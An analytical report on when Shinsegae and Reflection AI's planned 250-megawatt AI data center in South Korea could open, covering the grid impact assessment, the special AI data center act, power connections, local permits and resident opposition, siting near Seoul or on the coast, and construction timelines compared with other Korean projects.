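By December 5, 2026, neither partner had announced a site or the joint venture they planned to form by the end of the year. They can't begin most of the approvals a large data center needs in South Korea until they have a site. If they choose one outside the Seoul area early in 2027 and everything goes well, a first phase could open in the first half of 2029, but late 2030 is more realistic.

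### Land and the grid review

At the density of other Korean projects, 250 megawatts would need about 95,000 square meters, or roughly 13 soccer fields. GS in Donghae, SGC in Gunsan and Samsung SDS in Gumi all allow about 380 square meters per megawatt. (The Gumi figure assumes the full 120 megawatts on the 46,000 square meters that Nam reported.) NFD Korea plans a denser site in Dangjin, on the west coast, with six 50-megawatt buildings on about 43,000 square meters, according to an industry directory page, Baxtel's *Reflection AI*.

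Shinsegae builds shopping malls, so a plot of this size is ordinary for it, but one near a substation with 250 megawatts of spare capacity is harder to find.

Anyone in South Korea who wants to draw 10 megawatts or more normally has to pass a grid impact assessment before building. The government ran the system as a pilot from August 2024, and detailed rules took effect on November 16, 2026. Reviewers score each project out of 100, according to 이 (2026), in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*:

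| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Spare power supply in the area | 25 |
| How easily the grid could provide more | 20 |
| Measures to limit the project's effect on the grid | 10 |
| Self-sufficiency in power | 10 |
| Economic and social benefits | 10 |
| Fit with power policy | 10 |
| Contribution to national policy | 10 |
| Stability of the project | 5 |

Most projects need 70 points, but a data center in the capital region (Seoul, Incheon and the surrounding Gyeonggi Province) needs 75. A project scores nothing on the largest item if the local grid has no spare supply, which leaves at most 75 points from the other items. A data center in the capital region would then need full marks on all of those items, or bonus points to make up the difference.

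A site outside the capital region can earn 5 extra points for its location and up to 15 for spreading demand more evenly across the grid. A project that earns all 20 could pass with only half of the basic points. Reviewers can deduct up to 15 points from a project that makes demand more concentrated.

The partners would have a lot of competition for power. Between August 2024 and June 2026, companies applied for 67.4 gigawatts, 93 percent of it for data centers, according to *“AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026). Projects totaling 39.9 gigawatts passed the first screening, but only 7 gigawatts had completed the full review. The other 33 gigawatts that passed the screening are more than 130 times the capacity Shinsegae wants.

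The November rules also bar developers from transferring their approval. If Shinsegae applied in its own name now, a joint venture formed later might have to apply again. The partners therefore have a good reason to form the joint venture first, as they intend, but any delay in forming it also delays the review.

### A special law for AI data centers

The partners may be able to skip the grid review altogether under South Korea's new special act on AI data centers, which gives sites outside the capital region special treatment in that review. The government promulgated the act on June 9, 2026, according to Edaily, and it takes effect on March 10, 2027. Under the act, developers can apply to the science ministry to have their permits processed together, and the government can create special zones for AI data centers, according to 최 (2026), in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?*.

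This exemption applies only below a size limit, which the government is to set by decree. A draft outline from September based the limit on the power a customer contracts for and counted a site's total after any expansion, so the partners probably couldn't stay under it by applying for 50 megawatts at a time. If the limit is set below 250 megawatts, they will need the full review.

Projects that still need a review may get through it faster. The government announced on November 20 that it would review AI data centers first, including those of a gigawatt or more, according to Edaily's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026). In the special zones, reviewers will drop the non-technical part, normally worth 45 of the 100 points.

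The slow start may have hurt the partners less than it seems. A company that chose a coastal site in April 2027 might face less paperwork than one that chose the same site a year earlier. But the exemption will attract other developers too, and the September outline set no deadline for exempt projects to start building. Under the ordinary rules, a developer must apply for a grid connection within a year, so it can't reserve capacity and leave the land empty. Without a similar deadline, rivals could take the best sites before Shinsegae is ready and leave them unused.

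### Power lines, permits and neighbors

After the review, the developer signs a supply contract with Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled utility that runs the grid. KEPCO normally supplies customers that need 10 to 400 megawatts at 154,000 volts. Shinsegae's site would fall within that range even if the 250 megawatts were for the computers alone and the whole site needed a connection of about 390 megawatts.

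If a nearby substation has spare capacity, the site needs only a short line of its own, like the one GS is planning from the Bukpyeong substation. The wait can be much longer if KEPCO has to strengthen the network behind the substation. One 345,000-volt line in South Chungcheong Province opened in April 2025, about 21 years after KEPCO began the project.

*앞으로 민간기업도 송전망 건설한다…‘3대 메가’ 전력수요 대응* (김, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, the National Assembly passed laws that let private companies build transmission lines, which only KEPCO could do before. This could bring in more money and builders, but it won't by itself persuade residents to accept pylons, and their opposition often delays new lines.

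The technical requirements for connecting to the grid are also about to change. 이 (2026) reports in *AI 데이터센터 전력 0.001초마다 '출렁'…정부, 전용 그리드코드 만든다* that the government promised a connection code specifically for AI data centers by the end of 2026, because their demand can jump by megawatts within a thousandth of a second. The capacitors in Nvidia's racks may absorb some of these swings, but if the code requires more, the joint venture might have to add batteries.

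Under the new special act, a data center still needs a building permit from the local government. In Gumi, Samsung SDS announced its investment in January 2026 and got the city's approval in late August, according to Nam. In Donghae, GS took less than five months after its local agreement to pass the grid review, obtain a building permit, brief residents and break ground, according to 장.

Shinsegae's data center could face opposition from neighbors, as a project one-fifth its size has in Incheon. Residents and shopkeepers in Wonchang-dong, a port district of the city, oppose a 50-megawatt data center and say construction must not start without their consent, according to *인천 북항 50MW 데이터센터 건립 논란… 주민들 “동의 없는 착공 안 돼”* (이, 2026).

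A bill in the National Assembly from Chae Hyun-il and nine other lawmakers would give such neighbors more influence. It would require large AI data centers to get a permit from the mayor or governor, separate from the building permit. The developer's plans would have to be made public, and officials would have to hear residents and consider the effects on homes and schools before deciding. Chae's office said the idea came from complaints in the Yeongdeungpo district of Seoul, where four data centers operate and nine more are on the way, some of them next to schools.

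The bill leaves the definition of "large" to a later decree, but a 250-megawatt data center would very likely qualify. Cloud companies worry that an extra permit without clear criteria or a deadline would undo the time saved by the special act. A science ministry official expected the National Assembly to examine the bill carefully because it creates a new regulatory power.

### Near Seoul or near the power plants

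About half of all South Koreans live in the capital region, and most cloud customers have their offices there. The big nuclear and coal-fired power stations are mostly on the coast, where they can use seawater for cooling and receive coal by ship. Their electricity reaches Seoul over long transmission lines, which have not kept up with demand. On the east coast, power stations can produce more than the lines can carry, so a data center next to them can use the surplus.

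GS cited the abundant power generation around Donghae as a reason for building there, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export growth* (2026). NFD Korea says it has construction permits and a 300-megawatt power agreement with KEPCO in Dangjin, which has one of the country's largest coal-fired power stations.

Other developers have made the same choice. The grid review's pilot covered 28 data centers in the capital region, totaling 1.9 gigawatts, and 64 elsewhere, totaling 7 gigawatts. The data centers averaged 68 megawatts each in the capital region and 109 megawatts each in the rest of the country.

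Distance adds delay. 서 lists fast network connections and stable power among the things a data center must provide. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the cable from Seoul to Donghae is 300 kilometers long, the round trip takes three milliseconds. Beam takes about 20 milliseconds to produce a single token in a busy session, so a person chatting with it would never notice the added delay.

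The delay adds up when two computers exchange many short messages in turn. If a program in Seoul has to query a database in Donghae 200 times, and each query depends on the previous answer, it loses 0.6 seconds. A bank with its main systems in Seoul might therefore move a whole application to the remote site or keep it all in Seoul, rather than split it between the two. Training a model or summarizing a million documents overnight works equally well from anywhere in the country.

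Staffing is a smaller problem than it might seem. GS expects its first 1.2 gigawatts to need about 1,000 workers once running, including those in indirect jobs. At the same ratio, 250 megawatts would need about 200. Electricians and technicians have to live nearby, and the venture might have to pay more to attract experienced ones, but software engineers and salespeople could stay in Seoul.

Most Korean operators rent space to companies that want to be able to visit their own machines, which favors Seoul. Cloud customers never touch the hardware, so Shinsegae's plan is better suited to a remote site. Some banks and ministries would still want to inspect the building, and many would want a backup at a second location, wherever the first one was.

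Taken together, these points favor the coast. A cloud business can live with three milliseconds, but it can't open without power.

### Progress since March 2026

When the partners signed the MOU in March, they gave themselves until the end of 2026 to form the joint venture. Lee reported that in early September they were still working to form the venture and choosing a site.

In the most recent report, a December 4 article on Shinsegae's investment in Prometheus, Edaily described the group as pursuing the data center alongside its investments in foreign technology companies. This confirms that the plan is still active, but not that it has advanced. Nearly nine months after the MOU, the only further agreement the partners have announced is about AI for shops.

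Reflection AI and Shinsegae could still meet their deadline for the joint venture, since registering a company is quick and they had more than three weeks left. But they could register it with a token amount of capital and leave the ownership shares, funding and site for later, so an announcement that settles those would be a better sign of progress.

Baxtel lists a "Reflection AI: Incheon Campus" in the Cheongna IHP industrial complex, with an opening in 2028 and expansions through 2032, but this location is speculation unless one of the partners confirms it. The listing cites no statement from either company, and Shinsegae was still looking for a site in September. The listed price of $6.8 billion looks like the Korean press estimate of 10 trillion won converted into dollars.

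Cheongna is a reasonable guess, because Shinsegae is already developing a Starfield mall there. But the directory may have confused the project with another one. A different developer plans a 50-megawatt AI data center in Cheongna, and kt cloud will design, build and operate it, according to Edaily's *청라에 50MW급 AI 데이터센터 들어선다…kt cloud, 설계·운영 맡는다* (2026).

Cheongna would be a difficult place for a 250-megawatt data center. It is in the capital region, so the project would need 75 points in the grid review and couldn't use the new exemption. It is also in the same part of Incheon as Wonchang-dong, where residents are fighting a site a fifth of the size.

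### When could it open?

Other projects give an idea of how long construction takes. *현대엔지니어링 8700억 규모 ‘인천 원창동 데이터센터 사업’ 수주* (홍, 2026) gives the dates for Wonchang-dong, and Baxtel gives those for Ansan.

| Project | In the capital region? | Construction start | Planned completion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS, Donghae, first 100 MW | No | November 2026 | Second quarter of 2028 | 16–19 |
| Samsung SDS, Gumi, 60 MW | No | By November 2026 | End of 2028 | About 26 |
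| kt cloud, Ansan, 50 MW | Yes | October 2026 | 2029 | 26–38 |
| Wonchang-dong, 50 MW | Yes | November 2026 (planned) | Second half of 2029 | 32–37 |
| Cheongna, 50 MW | Yes | Fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) | First quarter of 2030 | About 39 |

SK and Amazon's 100-megawatt site in Ulsan also fits the pattern. According to IEEE ComSoc, it was to break ground in August 2025 and start operating in 2027, which would be 16 to 28 months later.

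The sites near Seoul are no bigger than the others but mostly take longer to build. One reason may be that land there is expensive, so developers build underground. The Cheongna building will have two basement floors, and the Yongin building has four, according to LG. The Yongin building is finished, so its timeline is a useful check on the other plans. LG's IT company announced its contract in March 2022, and the building was completed in 2025, according to BizHanKook, so it took about three years or more.

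The next table applies these times to the first phase of Shinsegae's project, assuming 50 to 100 megawatts. The fast case uses GS's approval and construction times, and the middle case uses Samsung SDS's. The slow case assumes a site near Seoul, a year for approvals and the construction time planned in Cheongna. The joint venture dates, the months for choosing a site and the three months for installing and testing the chips are assumptions.

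| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the joint venture | December 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| Choose a site | 3 months: March 2027 | 6 months: September 2027 | 9 months: March 2028 |
| Get approvals and break ground | 5 months: August 2027 | 10 months: July 2028 | 12 months: March 2029 |
| Build the first phase | 18 months: February 2029 | 26 months: September 2030 | 39 months: June 2032 |
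| Install and test the chips | 3 months: May 2029 | 3 months: December 2030 | 3 months: September 2032 |

The fast case requires a lot of luck. GS has energy and construction companies, already runs a power station in Donghae, and had the president's support. Shinsegae has no power business, and its construction company is losing money. The partners would also have to arrange financing in the same months, since few lenders will pay for a building before they know who will rent the chips inside it.

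The full 250 megawatts would take longer. Naver expects to need about a year to go from 55 megawatts to 200, and GS expects to need up to a year and a half to finish the rest of its first phase. If Shinsegae's later phases follow one to two years after the first, the site would be fully open sometime between mid-2030 and the end of 2032 in the fast and middle cases.

The partners could save time by joining a developer that already has land and a power agreement. The ban on transferring approvals makes it harder to buy one, but the joint venture could rent a building or invest in the company that holds the approval. Projects totaling 33 gigawatts are stuck partway through the review, so some of their developers are probably looking for a partner with customers or chips. Neither Shinsegae nor Reflection has announced such talks.

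The partners' own schedule may be slower than the middle case. Digital Today reported in April that they aimed to start construction before 2030, so they could break ground as late as December 2029. If they started then and needed 18 to 39 months for construction and three more for the chips, the first customers would arrive between September 2031 and June 2033.
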